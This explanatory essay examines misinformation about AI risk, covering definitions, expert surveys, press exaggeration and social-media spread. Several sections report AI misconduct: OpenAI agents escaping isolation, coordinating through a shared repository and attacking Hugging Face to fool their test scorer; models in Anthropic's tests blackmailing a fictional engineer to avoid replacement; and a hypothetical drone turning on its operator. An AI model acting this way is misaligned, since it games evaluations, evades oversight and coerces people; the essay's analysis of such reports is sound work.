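# Misinformation about AI risk and how people decide which sources to trust

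## What counts as misinformation about AI risk

Misinformation about AI risk is false or misleading information about the dangers of artificial intelligence. It includes invented or exaggerated dangers and denials of dangers that investigators have documented. AI risk covers several kinds of harm. People can misuse AI systems, for example to break into computers or develop a biological weapon. Systems can cause accidents, such as when a medical program gives bad advice. Developers can lose control of a system that acts against their instructions. AI can also harm a society while working as intended, by eliminating jobs or making surveillance cheap.

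Misinformation about AI risk consists of false claims about the dangers of AI, whether they come from people or AI systems. Catalogs of AI risk often use "misinformation" to mean falsehoods that AI systems produce, on any subject. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of how 272 experts rank the dangers of AI, has an entry for systems that inadvertently generate or spread incorrect information.

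### Terms

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone means to deceive. Disinformation is misinformation spread with intent to deceive. The 150 academics who answered *A survey of expert views on misinformation* agreed that the term covers both false and misleading information, but they disagreed about the importance of intent. The National Academies report *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025) leaves intent out of its definition, because intent belongs to the person who shares a claim and is hard to establish once many people have passed the claim on. Similarly, when a company understates an AI risk or a campaigner overstates one, outsiders can often check the statement but rarely the motive.

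Misleading information can be literally true. The committee gives the example of a 2022 newspaper headline reporting that vaccinated people made up a majority of COVID deaths. The headline was accurate because the great majority of the most vulnerable people had been vaccinated. Opponents of vaccination circulated it to suggest, falsely, that vaccines did not work.

A sensational claim is one presented to alarm or excite people more than its evidence justifies. It may still be partly true, so flatly denying it can also mislead. An unresolved claim is one that informed experts disagree about and nobody can yet call true or false.

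Source reliability is how closely a source's claims match the facts. Trust is a person's willingness to accept those claims, whether or not the source is reliable. Trust often doesn't match reliability. People may disbelieve a company's broadly accurate account of its own failure, or believe a famous scholar who is wrong about a neighboring field. Calibrated trust rises and falls with the source's actual reliability.

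### Clearly false claims and unresolved ones

Most research on misinformation concerns questions with a known answer, such as whether vaccines cause autism. In *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute applied that research to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that is significantly more intelligent than humans in all major respects. Baum described the paper as the first extended study of misinformation about superintelligence, and most of it surveys ways to prevent or correct that misinformation.

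Baum distinguished claims that are already clearly false from claims that may later prove false. The main example of a clearly false claim came from the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, who had written that, as far as he knew, "there are no projects to build an AGI." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. Pinker argued that such a project would be commercially dubious and that the concept was "barely coherent." Baum replied that a recent survey had identified 45 AGI projects in many countries, including one at Harvard. Among the others were DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014 for £400 million, and OpenAI, then a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledged funding.

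The count disproves the claim that no projects existed. Baum went further and called everything in Pinker's sentence after "as far as I know" clearly false, which seems too strong. In 2018, whether AGI would be profitable was partly a forecast. The projects, research journal and professional society that Baum cited don't show that the concept is coherent, since people can organize around a confused idea. A careful correction would have separated the one plainly false statement in Pinker's sentence from the two arguable ones.

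Claims that may later prove false are harder to classify. In one of Baum's examples, the philosopher Nick Bostrom worries that an AI would learn to deceive its testers before they realized it was unsafe, while the AI researcher Ben Goertzel expects that testers could examine the system before it became superintelligent. Baum reasoned that only one of these views can be correct, so the other qualifies as misinformation, even though nobody yet knows which it is. This follows from a definition Baum borrowed from earlier research, under which misinformation includes information that people first present as true and later find to be false.

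The label "misinformation" is not useful while experts still disagree about a claim. If they disagree about whether superintelligence will arrive, both sides already know that one of them must be wrong. Calling the losing side misinformed, without knowing which side that is, does not help a developer decide how to test a system or a reader decide whom to believe. False beliefs can still do harm during the disagreement, since a developer who is wrong about testing could build a dangerous system long before the experts agree.

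In many disputes, both sides could be right. Baum conceded that Bostrom could be right about some AI systems and Goertzel about others. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, found the same thing on a larger scale. They used several language models to break down the arguments that guests had made on Lex Fridman's podcast, then paired optimistic conclusions about AI with pessimistic ones. On existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity, 82% of the pairs contradicted each other, compared with 37% on employment and 26% on human relationships. In the remaining pairs, one person could consistently hold both conclusions. These figures come from a single podcast and rely on automated reading, although two people checked the extracted arguments for a sample of thirty speakers. Opponents rarely disagreed about current facts, which leaves little for a fact-checker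 to check. Their disagreements were mostly about forecasts and about what causes what, and in the debate over AI companions also about values and definitions.

Using the label too early also does harm. Doctors who disagree about whether breast cancer screening should start at 40 or at 50 have accused one another, in medical journals, of spreading misinformation or recommending unethical actions. Yet the National Academies committee concluded that the data support either recommendation. One camp gives priority to finding cancers, and the other to avoiding overdiagnosis and saving scarce resources. AI experts could easily fall into a similar quarrel, since each side has some evidence for calling the other uninformed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts in which those least concerned about catastrophe were the least familiar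 with concepts from AI safety research, while the most concerned were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning.

The committee's own definition, which is more useful here, counts a claim as misinformation when it is "inconsistent with the weight of accepted scientific evidence at the time." If the evidence does not yet clearly favor either side, the claim is unresolved and should not be called misinformation. The committee acknowledged that this standard has a weakness, because authorities with money and prominent platforms have more influence than dissenters over what passes for consensus. The problem is worse in AI because the companies that build the systems hold much of the evidence about them.

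People can spread misinformation about AI risk even while the risk itself is unresolved. For example, it is false to say that scientists have proved that AI will destroy humanity, or that no serious scientist worries about it. Both claims are about the current state of the debate, so they can be corrected now, whatever happens later.

### Who sends and who receives

Baum also listed the groups that matter most as senders or audiences of misinformation about superintelligence, in approximate order of importance:

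- Research groups that may be building superintelligence. They matter especially as audiences, because a false belief about safety could lead them to misjudge their own system.
- The institutions around those groups, including companies, universities, funders and governments. Baum singled out corporations as possible senders because other industries have a long history of making their products sound safer than they are.
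- Prominent voices, including safety and policy specialists, other AI researchers, public intellectuals and celebrities.
- The general public, in its roles as citizens and consumers.

The order reflects its date. In 2018 Baum thought the public's role might be small because private companies did most AI development, and he treated ordinary people almost entirely as receivers of misinformation. In the summer of 2026, social media users started two false claims about AI, one exaggerating a danger and the other denying one.

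### Errors in both directions

Claims that assert or deny a danger can be true or false. Two events in 2026 provide examples of all four combinations.

| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Asserts a danger** | Hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company without human direction | An AI model hacked the US National Security Agency |
| **Denies a danger** | No AI broke into the National Security Agency from outside | The attack by OpenAI's agents was a marketing stunt |

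The most detailed independent evidence for the improbable-sounding claim about OpenAI's agents is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents, programs that take many steps on their own toward a goal, and OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared software repository, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI confirmed the intrusion in *The Hugging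 Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and called it a "warning shot."

METR's investigation had limits. Its three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, worked from data the company provided, and left much of the reading to AI tools that they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the researchers said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted otherwise. However, OpenAI is not the only source confirming that the attack happened. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by an "autonomous AI agent system" on July 16, five days before OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own.

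Early accounts of the attack understated its scale. People first believed that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Willison (2026) wrote on July 22, in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, that the model had broken in to steal the answers to its test. METR's findings later made this explanation of the motive look incomplete. By the committee's standard it was not misinformation, because it matched the evidence available at the time.

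Many people dismissed the incident as a marketing stunt. Alderson, in *The first known runaway AI agent*, had the impression that most commentators did, though nobody seems to have counted. Alderson's main argument against them was that Hugging Face had published first, without naming OpenAI. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a column whose author discloses having a fiancé at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, added that law enforcement had become involved and that OpenAI had failed to notice the attack for several days. These points are strong evidence that the attack was real, but much weaker evidence about OpenAI's publicity. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert interviewed in Straight Arrow's news article *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, accepted that the breach had happened but called OpenAI's statement a public relations exercise first and an admission second. He thought the real story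 was recklessness, in the form of weak guardrails, a leaky test environment and poor monitoring. Even if he is right about all of this, the claim that the incident was a stunt is still false.

The claim that AI had hacked the National Security Agency (NSA) began with an accurate quotation. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner said that the agency's head, General Joshua Rudd, had described how Anthropic's model Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. *The Economist* quoted the remark, and social media users presented it as news of a breach. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explained that the remark concerned a red-team exercise, in which an organization simulates an attack on itself to find weaknesses. The journalist who had quoted Warner wrote that taking the words literally would be a mistake and regretted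 not adding caveats. This clarification came on June 21, a week after the original article, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems*.

The denial was true, but only about the breach. One analyst pointed out that Mythos could not have broken in remotely, because the agency's classified systems have no connection to outside networks. That is a fair reply to the story of an outside hack, but it doesn't address the part of the sensational claim that was true, which was how well the model performed once the agency's own testers had let it in.

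### A test for a single claim

When readers see a new claim about AI, they can first ask whether it concerns a past event, a measurement or a forecast, and then ask what would show it to be false.

Claims about a past event can be checked against records and the accounts of people with different interests. It helps when the victim and the attacker give the same account, as Hugging Face and OpenAI did. The date of a statement also matters. On July 16 Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets, while it was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customer data. In late August OpenAI disclosed that agents had copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset on Hugging Face. The July statement described what the company had found by then, so anyone who repeats it months later should look for a newer one.

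The story of a breach is false, but the "within hours" figure is unconfirmed. To check it, a reader would need to know what other tools the testers used and what they counted as breaking in, and the NSA has not published its results.

Some disputes fit none of the three categories. Several people told Platformer that the attack was no cause for worry because software cannot have intentions. Server logs can establish whether the agents broke into Hugging Face, and they do, but they cannot settle this dispute, which is largely about the meaning of "intention."

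Forecasts are the hardest claims to check, and it often helps to examine the reasoning behind them. In the reconstruction by Koçak and colleagues, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that catastrophic risks are manageable partly because breakthroughs will spread quickly through the industry, leaving nobody with a lasting lead. Events could contradict that within a few years if one company pulled far ahead and stayed there. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent system. A sound proof that some method of control could never fail would refute this, but a long run of safe years would not, because it would not guarantee that control would last.

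## How research findings become misleading claims

Many misleading claims about AI risk start from a real study, test or speech. Researchers describe their work in a long document, which they or a press office then summarize. A journalist writes a story from the summary, an editor adds a headline, and other people repeat the headline in posts and talks. Each version is shorter than the last, and writers tend to cut the details that limit what a finding means.

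Four of these details matter most for claims about AI. The first is the denominator, the number of people or cases behind a percentage, which helps only if readers also know how the researchers chose them. The second is the conditions of a test, including what the testers told a model and which options they left open to it. The third is uncertainty, which is lost when someone reduces a range to a single number. The fourth is whether a scenario was imagined, because people may retell it as a real event.

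### Exaggeration in press releases

The best evidence on where research findings become exaggerated comes from health research. In 2014, Petroc Sumner and colleagues published *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* in the BMJ, a medical journal. They compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the journal articles behind them and the 668 news stories that resulted.

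| Type of exaggeration | Share of press releases with it | Share of news stories with it, if the press release had it | Share of news stories with it, if the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to readers than the article gave | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A claim of cause and effect from a mere correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from research on animals | 36% | 86% | 10% |

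Much of the exaggeration was therefore already in press releases before journalists reported the studies. The comparison cannot prove that the releases caused exaggeration in the news, since an exciting study might tempt both press officers and journalists to overstate it. Adams and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial, *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), by editing some press releases to match the strength of the evidence. Headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the press release did, and 32% of the time otherwise. When the team grouped releases by the wording they had assigned instead of the wording that went out, the figures were 56% and 52%. They found no sign that careful releases got less coverage.

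Nobody seems to have made a comparable count for AI, but the same thing happens there. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several AI companies signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) described this as a warning of a "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War." That turned a comparison of priorities into a comparison of the sizes of the risks. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is much less likely than nuclear war could still consistently sign the statement, for example because governments already work on nuclear war and neglect AI.

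### "Half of AI researchers"

In early 2023, people debating AI in public began regularly citing the claim that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who campaign against harmful technology, cited it three times in their widely shared talk *The AI Dilemma*. The physicist Max Tegmark repeated it in *Time*, and Harris, Raskin and the historian Yuval Noah Harari repeated it in *The New York Times*.

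The number came from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The group contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. It received 738 replies, some of them partial, a 17% response rate. To keep the survey short, the group gave many questions only to random subsets of people. Three questions mentioned extinction.

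| Question in 2022 | People who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely are future AI advances to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| How likely is human inability to control advanced AI to cause the same outcome? | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| If machines one day outperform people at every task, how likely is the long-run effect to be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)"? | 559 | 5% | 14% |

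"Half" came from the question about control, on which 81 of the 162 people answered 10% or more. The claim then grew as people repeated it. Harari and his co-authors wrote of "over 700 top academics and researchers," which is roughly the number who answered any part of the survey. Retellings described authors at two conferences as AI researchers in general. Most also dropped "severe disempowerment," which could include a future in which people survive but no longer have any say in what happens. In a post promoting the talk, Harris wrote that half of those surveyed saw a 10% chance that "EVERYONE DIES."

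#### The critics' case

The communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt called the claim false in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* and asked *The New York Times* and *Time* to correct it. She argued that 81 people, some of them students, could not represent a field of hundreds of thousands. She also objected that the questions were vague and set no time limit, that the survey was not peer reviewed, and that its organizers had ties to groups focused on existential risk. Sundin (2023), in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, added that campaigners had picked the question with the higher median. He also pointed out that, on the broadest question, respondents gave an "extremely good" outcome a mean probability of 24%, compared with 14% for an extremely bad one.

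The 4% response rate for the control question, Sundin's most quotable argument, is also misleading. He divided the 162 answers by all 4,271 people invited, which counted the hundreds of respondents who never saw the question as refusals. In the 2023 round, 96% of the people who saw a typical question answered it, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The meaningful response rate for 2022 is the overall 17%.

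The small number of answers is also a weaker objection than it looks, because the organizers chose the 162 at random and chance alone would move a result of 50% by only about eight percentage points in either direction. Answers to the broadest question give further support, since 48% of its 559 respondents put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, though a quarter put it at 0%. However, the respondents were assuming that machines would one day outperform people at everything, and they may have been thinking of disasters short of extinction.

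The more serious doubts are whether the people who did not reply would have answered differently, and whether those who did reply could give a sensible estimate at all. The 2022 results cannot settle either question.

#### The larger survey of 2023

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023, this time inviting authors from six leading conferences and journals. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported 2,778 replies from 18,459 working email addresses, or 15%. AI Impacts offered respondents $50. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people worried about extinction would have no special reason to accept.

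Many more people answered, but the medians were again 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment from future AI advances (1,321 answers) and 10% for the version about losing control (661 answers). A new question, limited to the next 100 years, also had a median of 5%. Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave these outcomes at least a 10% chance. The 51% must come from the question about losing control, because only that question had a median as high as 10%. On the broadest question, the share fell from 48% to 38% and the mean fell from 14% to 9%.

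Weiss-Blatt's complaint about peer review is also weaker now, because the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* later published the 2023 results in a version by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, also titled *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The journal had already published the near-identical 2016 survey.

AI Impacts then checked whether worried people had inflated the results by replying more often. Among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median was still 5%. Only about 10% called the subject a particular interest of theirs. This is good evidence that the 5% median was not the result of worried people replying more often.

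The survey is weaker evidence about the views of people who dislike this kind of survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them took the perspective of an "AI-doomer." Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because nobody had specified how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, who ignored the invitation, suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply. That would make the answers more alarming only if junior researchers are also more worried.

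The answers are also inconsistent. Extinction through loss of control is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet it had the higher median in both surveys. In 2022 AI Impacts suggested that this could be noise, or the common mistake of finding a detailed story more believable than a general one. Noise became a less likely explanation when the gap reappeared in the later survey, which had several times as many respondents.

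Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, and her colleagues gave a more extreme example from a related study by Karger and others. College graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed almost a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked. The lower estimates came from people who had first seen the odds of rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace replied in the FAQ that researchers had observed this effect only once, and that AI researchers who had thought more about the subject gave estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of their peers. Even so, she did not consider the forecasts highly reliable.

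#### From a median to a headline

News reports of the 2023 survey introduced new errors. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented the median of a very wide range of guesses as a shared conclusion. The article opened with a 5% chance that AI would "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", which combined the median from one question with the wording of another. The median for the question about control was 10%. A summary on the website OODA Loop reported that almost 58% of researchers saw a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome. In the paper, 58% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, and one respondent in ten put it at 25% or more.

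Specialists make small changes like this too. Field wrote in a summary of the survey that roughly 40% of respondents gave a chance above 10%, although Grace's figures also include everyone who answered exactly 10%.

#### What survives of the claim

An accurate version would be that about 40% to 50% of the researchers who replied, all of whom had recently published at leading AI venues, gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. "Half" is right only for the question about losing control. The survey doesn't support a claim about extinction alone, because no question separated it from disempowerment. Grace warns in the FAQ that simplifying the results to a "risk of extinction" can mislead, and says there is some evidence that respondents gave little of their probability to literal extinction.

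Weiss-Blatt was therefore right that the popular wording misleads, but the claim, though sensational, is partly true. The surveys also refute the opposite belief, that hardly anyone who works on AI takes the danger seriously. According to OODA Loop, Grace considers respondents' "general belief in a non-minuscule risk" more informative than any exact percentage.

#### The opposite exaggeration

A later survey led to a misleading claim in the other direction. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey of 4,260 researchers, conducted in the summer of 2024. The team thought that asking researchers for probabilities hid the diversity and uncertainty of their views, so it asked instead, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11%, ahead of misuse,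 misinformation and jobs.

A member of the team, writing as Karanam, presented this result to a general audience in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, whose title continues "Our survey suggests not." The survey question cannot support that conclusion because it recorded only each person's greatest worry, and someone whose greatest worry is misuse may also see a 10% chance of extinction. By the same reasoning, researchers would be unconcerned about unemployment, which 7% named, and about biased systems, which fewer than 5% named. The team also counted worries about alignment and control separately, at 4%, and Karanam acknowledges that the 3% is not the full story.

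AI Impacts and the London team report different response rates for the same 99,516 survey invitations. AI Impacts' figure of 4% is based on the 4,260 sets of answers that were analyzed, while the London team's 7.6% is based on the 7,595 people who started the survey.

Both surveys can be accurate, because they measured different things. In Field's smaller survey, 78% of AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which is compatible with only 3% naming extinction as their greatest worry. Who answers matters as much as the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question to an audience at Harvard, and the median answer was around 50%. The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI and extinction, and AI had advanced a great deal in the two years between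 the surveys.

Newer figures on related subjects are easy to confuse with the old claim. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, and in July 2025 Grace said the results should be out soon, in a reply to AlexChalk (2025), *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*. In November 2026, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI systems. That is a view about policy, not an estimate of the probability of extinction. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, from September 2026, is about one person's estimate, so it cannot confirm what half the field believes.

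### The drone that "killed its operator"

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. In a summary the society published online, Hamilton described training an AI-controlled drone in simulation to destroy anti-aircraft missiles. The drone earned points for each missile site it destroyed, but a human operator sometimes refused permission to attack. According to Hamilton, the drone then killed the operator because the operator was keeping it from its objective. After its trainers penalized that, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

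The story spread around the world on June 1. Some headlines didn't mention the simulation, so readers could easily conclude that a person had died. An Air Force spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, denied that the service had run any such simulation. In a correction added to the society's summary on June 2, Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had never run it, though he still considered the outcome plausible.

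The first and largest error was therefore in the primary document, which reported a simulation that never took place. A careful reader who traced the headlines to the society's page on June 1 could have corrected "killed" to "killed in a simulation," but would still have believed that the simulation had happened. To catch the error, someone had to ask the Air Force for a record of the test.

The problem Hamilton wanted to illustrate is real. A system that pursues a score may look for ways to raise it that its designers didn't intend, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. But the drone story is not evidence of this, because it was a thought experiment, which shows only what its author finds plausible.

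### The blackmail test

The blackmail experiment did take place, but people misreported its conditions in two opposite ways. Anthropic first described it on May 22, 2025, in the system card (a report on abilities and safety tests) for its model Claude Opus 4. The testers had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to invented emails. The emails indicated that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The testers also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. It threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs, even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values.

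*Agentic Misalignment*, a broader study that Lynch and colleagues published for Anthropic on June 20, tested 16 models from several companies. In one version of the blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed a fictional executive in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's plans, the blackmail nearly disappeared.

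The engineer, the company and the affair were all invented, and the testers deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement. Some people nevertheless retold the test as if an AI system had spontaneously blackmailed a real engineer to save itself. Lynch and colleagues wrote that they knew of no such behavior in real use. The researchers gave the models a goal, a threat to that goal and a compromising secret, and let them choose what to do. Other people dismissed the result by wrongly claiming that the researchers had instructed the models to commit blackmail.

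The model chose blackmail without being instructed to, in a situation built to make blackmail tempting. A summary that omits either fact is misleading. No single correction dealt with both misleading versions, but Anthropic's own documents contradicted them from the start, and anyone could check by opening either one.

How far the test's results apply to ordinary use is unresolved. Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that it believed the situation was real, and in 7% of those where it wrote that it was probably in a test. This suggests that the model was not merely playing a role, although a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why it acts. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (July 2025), Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argued that research on scheming AI relied too much on anecdotes and on language that attributes human motives to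 models. That is a fair criticism of how people interpret such tests, but it does not make the 96% figure wrong as a count of what happened in this one.

### Water and electricity for one query

People often say that a chatbot uses a bottle of water for every question. One source is *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (2023), in which Li, Ren and colleagues estimated that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, consumed half a liter of water for roughly 10 to 50 medium-length responses, depending on when and where it ran. They counted the water that power plants used as well as the water that cooled the data centers. Retellings replaced the 10 to 50 responses with a single response.

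But the claim that each response uses a bottle of water has a separate source. In September 2024, *The Washington Post*, working with Ren, estimated that writing a 100-word email with GPT-4 took 519 milliliters of water. People who repeat that figure quote it correctly but are wrong to apply it to every chatbot and every later year.

Company figures published in 2025 were far lower. In June Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said an average ChatGPT query used about a third of a milliliter of water, but he didn't explain how the company had calculated this. In August Google published a method along with its result. It found that the median text request to its Gemini assistant used 0.26 milliliters, or about five drops, which is about 2,000 times less than the figure for the email. Newer hardware and more efficient models explain part of the difference. Google also left out the water that power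 plants use, which Ren criticized. Five drops is a better estimate than a bottle for a short question to a recent chatbot, but people can overextend it too, for example by applying it to generating video or to an agent that works for hours on one task.

The best-known figure for the electricity used in an exchange with an AI chatbot is based partly on a remark about cost. In early 2023 John Hennessy, the chair of Google's parent company, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a normal search. Later that year the researcher Alex de Vries applied that ratio to the 0.3 watt-hours per search that Google had published in 2009, and got about 3 watt-hours per exchange. An outside estimate based on ChatGPT's servers came to 2.9, so the number looked well confirmed. Journalists and analysts then repeated it as though someone had measured it.

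In February 2025, the research group Epoch AI corrected the usual figure using more recent information about models and chips. It estimated that a typical ChatGPT query uses about 0.3 watt-hours, a tenth of the earlier number. A query that includes a very long document uses many times more. Altman's figure in June was 0.34 and Google's in August was 0.24. The agreement is reassuring for short text queries, though two of the three numbers come from companies with an interest in keeping them low. None of them measures the AI industry's total electricity use, which can grow even while each query uses less.

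## How claims about AI danger spread

Once someone has shortened a study or speech into a striking claim, how far the claim spreads depends on how many people share it, how widely platforms' software distributes it, whether members of close communities repeat it to one another, and whether journalists report it. Most research on these steps concerns claims about politics or health, and much less concerns claims about AI.

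### Why people share a post

People often share a post without considering whether it is true, even when they could tell. Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, showed about 1,000 Americans a mix of true and false political headlines. They asked some participants whether each headline was accurate and others whether they would share it. The first group rated true headlines as accurate 56 percentage points more often than false ones. The second group was only 6 points more willing to share true headlines than false ones, but 19 points more willing to share headlines that suited their own party than ones that didn't.

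Sundar and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing without clicking on news in social media*, examined more than 35 million public Facebook posts containing links and found that people had shared about 75% of the links without clicking on them. Those people would not have seen any caveat that appeared only in the article.

Negative wording attracts attention, though frightening wording may not. The website Upworthy used to test several headlines for the same story on random groups of readers. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analyzed about 105,000 of these headlines in *Negativity drives online news consumption*. Each additional negative word raised the click rate by about 2.3%. Words expressing sadness also raised it, but words expressing fear slightly lowered it. The study measured clicks rather than shares, and the stories were not about AI. Still, the result casts doubt on the common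 assumption that the most frightening version of a story always gets the most attention.

### What ranking by engagement does

Social media platforms choose which posts to show by predicting how each user will react. On March 31, 2023, Twitter (now X) published part of the software it used for this. The software estimated the probability of each possible reaction, multiplied it by a weight, and added up the results. A like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, and a reply 13.5.

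Suppose the software predicts that a user has a 4% chance of liking a calm post about AI safety and no chance of reacting otherwise. The post scores 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02. An alarming post with a 1% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.14, seven times as much. A reply calling the post nonsense counts as much as one agreeing with it, so critics can help a post spread by arguing with it. X has changed its system since then, so these weights only illustrate how such ranking works.

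In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the posts Twitter's ranking algorithm selected for each user with the newest posts from the accounts that user followed. Among political posts, 62% of those the algorithm selected expressed anger, compared with 52% of the newest ones. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm selected.

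Ranking does not necessarily favor falsehoods. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues switched some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a feed that showed the newest posts first. They reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023) that the change increased how much content these users saw from untrustworthy sources but did not detectably change their political attitudes over three months. Ranking by engagement promotes posts that provoke a reaction, which can include accurate posts about AI.

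### Whether false news travels further

The best-known evidence that false news spreads faster than true news is *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral. They traced about 126,000 chains of retweets on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, about stories that six fact-checking organizations had investigated. False stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true ones, and true stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. Automated accounts spread true and false stories at similar rates, so the difference came from human users.

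Vosoughi and colleagues also reported that false stories spread in differently shaped chains, which passed through more people in succession. Juul and Ugander (2021) questioned this in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, because a chain with 10,000 retweets has more chances to grow long than a chain with 100, whatever its subject. When they compared true and false chains of equal size, nearly all of the differences in shape disappeared.

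The reanalysis leaves the main finding in place, because the chains of shares for false stories were still larger. It suggests a simpler explanation for their size, that each person who saw a false story was somewhat more likely to pass it on. It also means that nobody can recognize a false claim about AI from its pattern of spread.

A more important limitation here is that the original sample came from fact-checkers, who investigate stories that someone already doubts. The true stories in the sample were therefore not typical news, and the study compared true and false claims that had all been disputed.

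Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) reviewed the evidence in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* and concluded that most people see little false and inflammatory content, and that exposure is concentrated among a small minority motivated to seek it out. In a study of Twitter during the 2016 US election, Grinberg and colleagues found that 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news sources.

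That conclusion applies to outright falsehoods, mostly from disreputable websites. Misleading stories from respectable sources can reach far more people. *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) found that links fact-checkers had flagged as false received 8.7 million views in early 2021. A single accurate but misleading *Chicago Tribune* story, about a doctor who died two weeks after a COVID vaccination, received about 55 million. The paper estimated that unflagged stories of this kind reduced Americans' willingness to be vaccinated 46 times as much as the flagged ones did. The most widely read claims about AI danger usually contain something true, so they resemble the *Tribune* story more than fake news.

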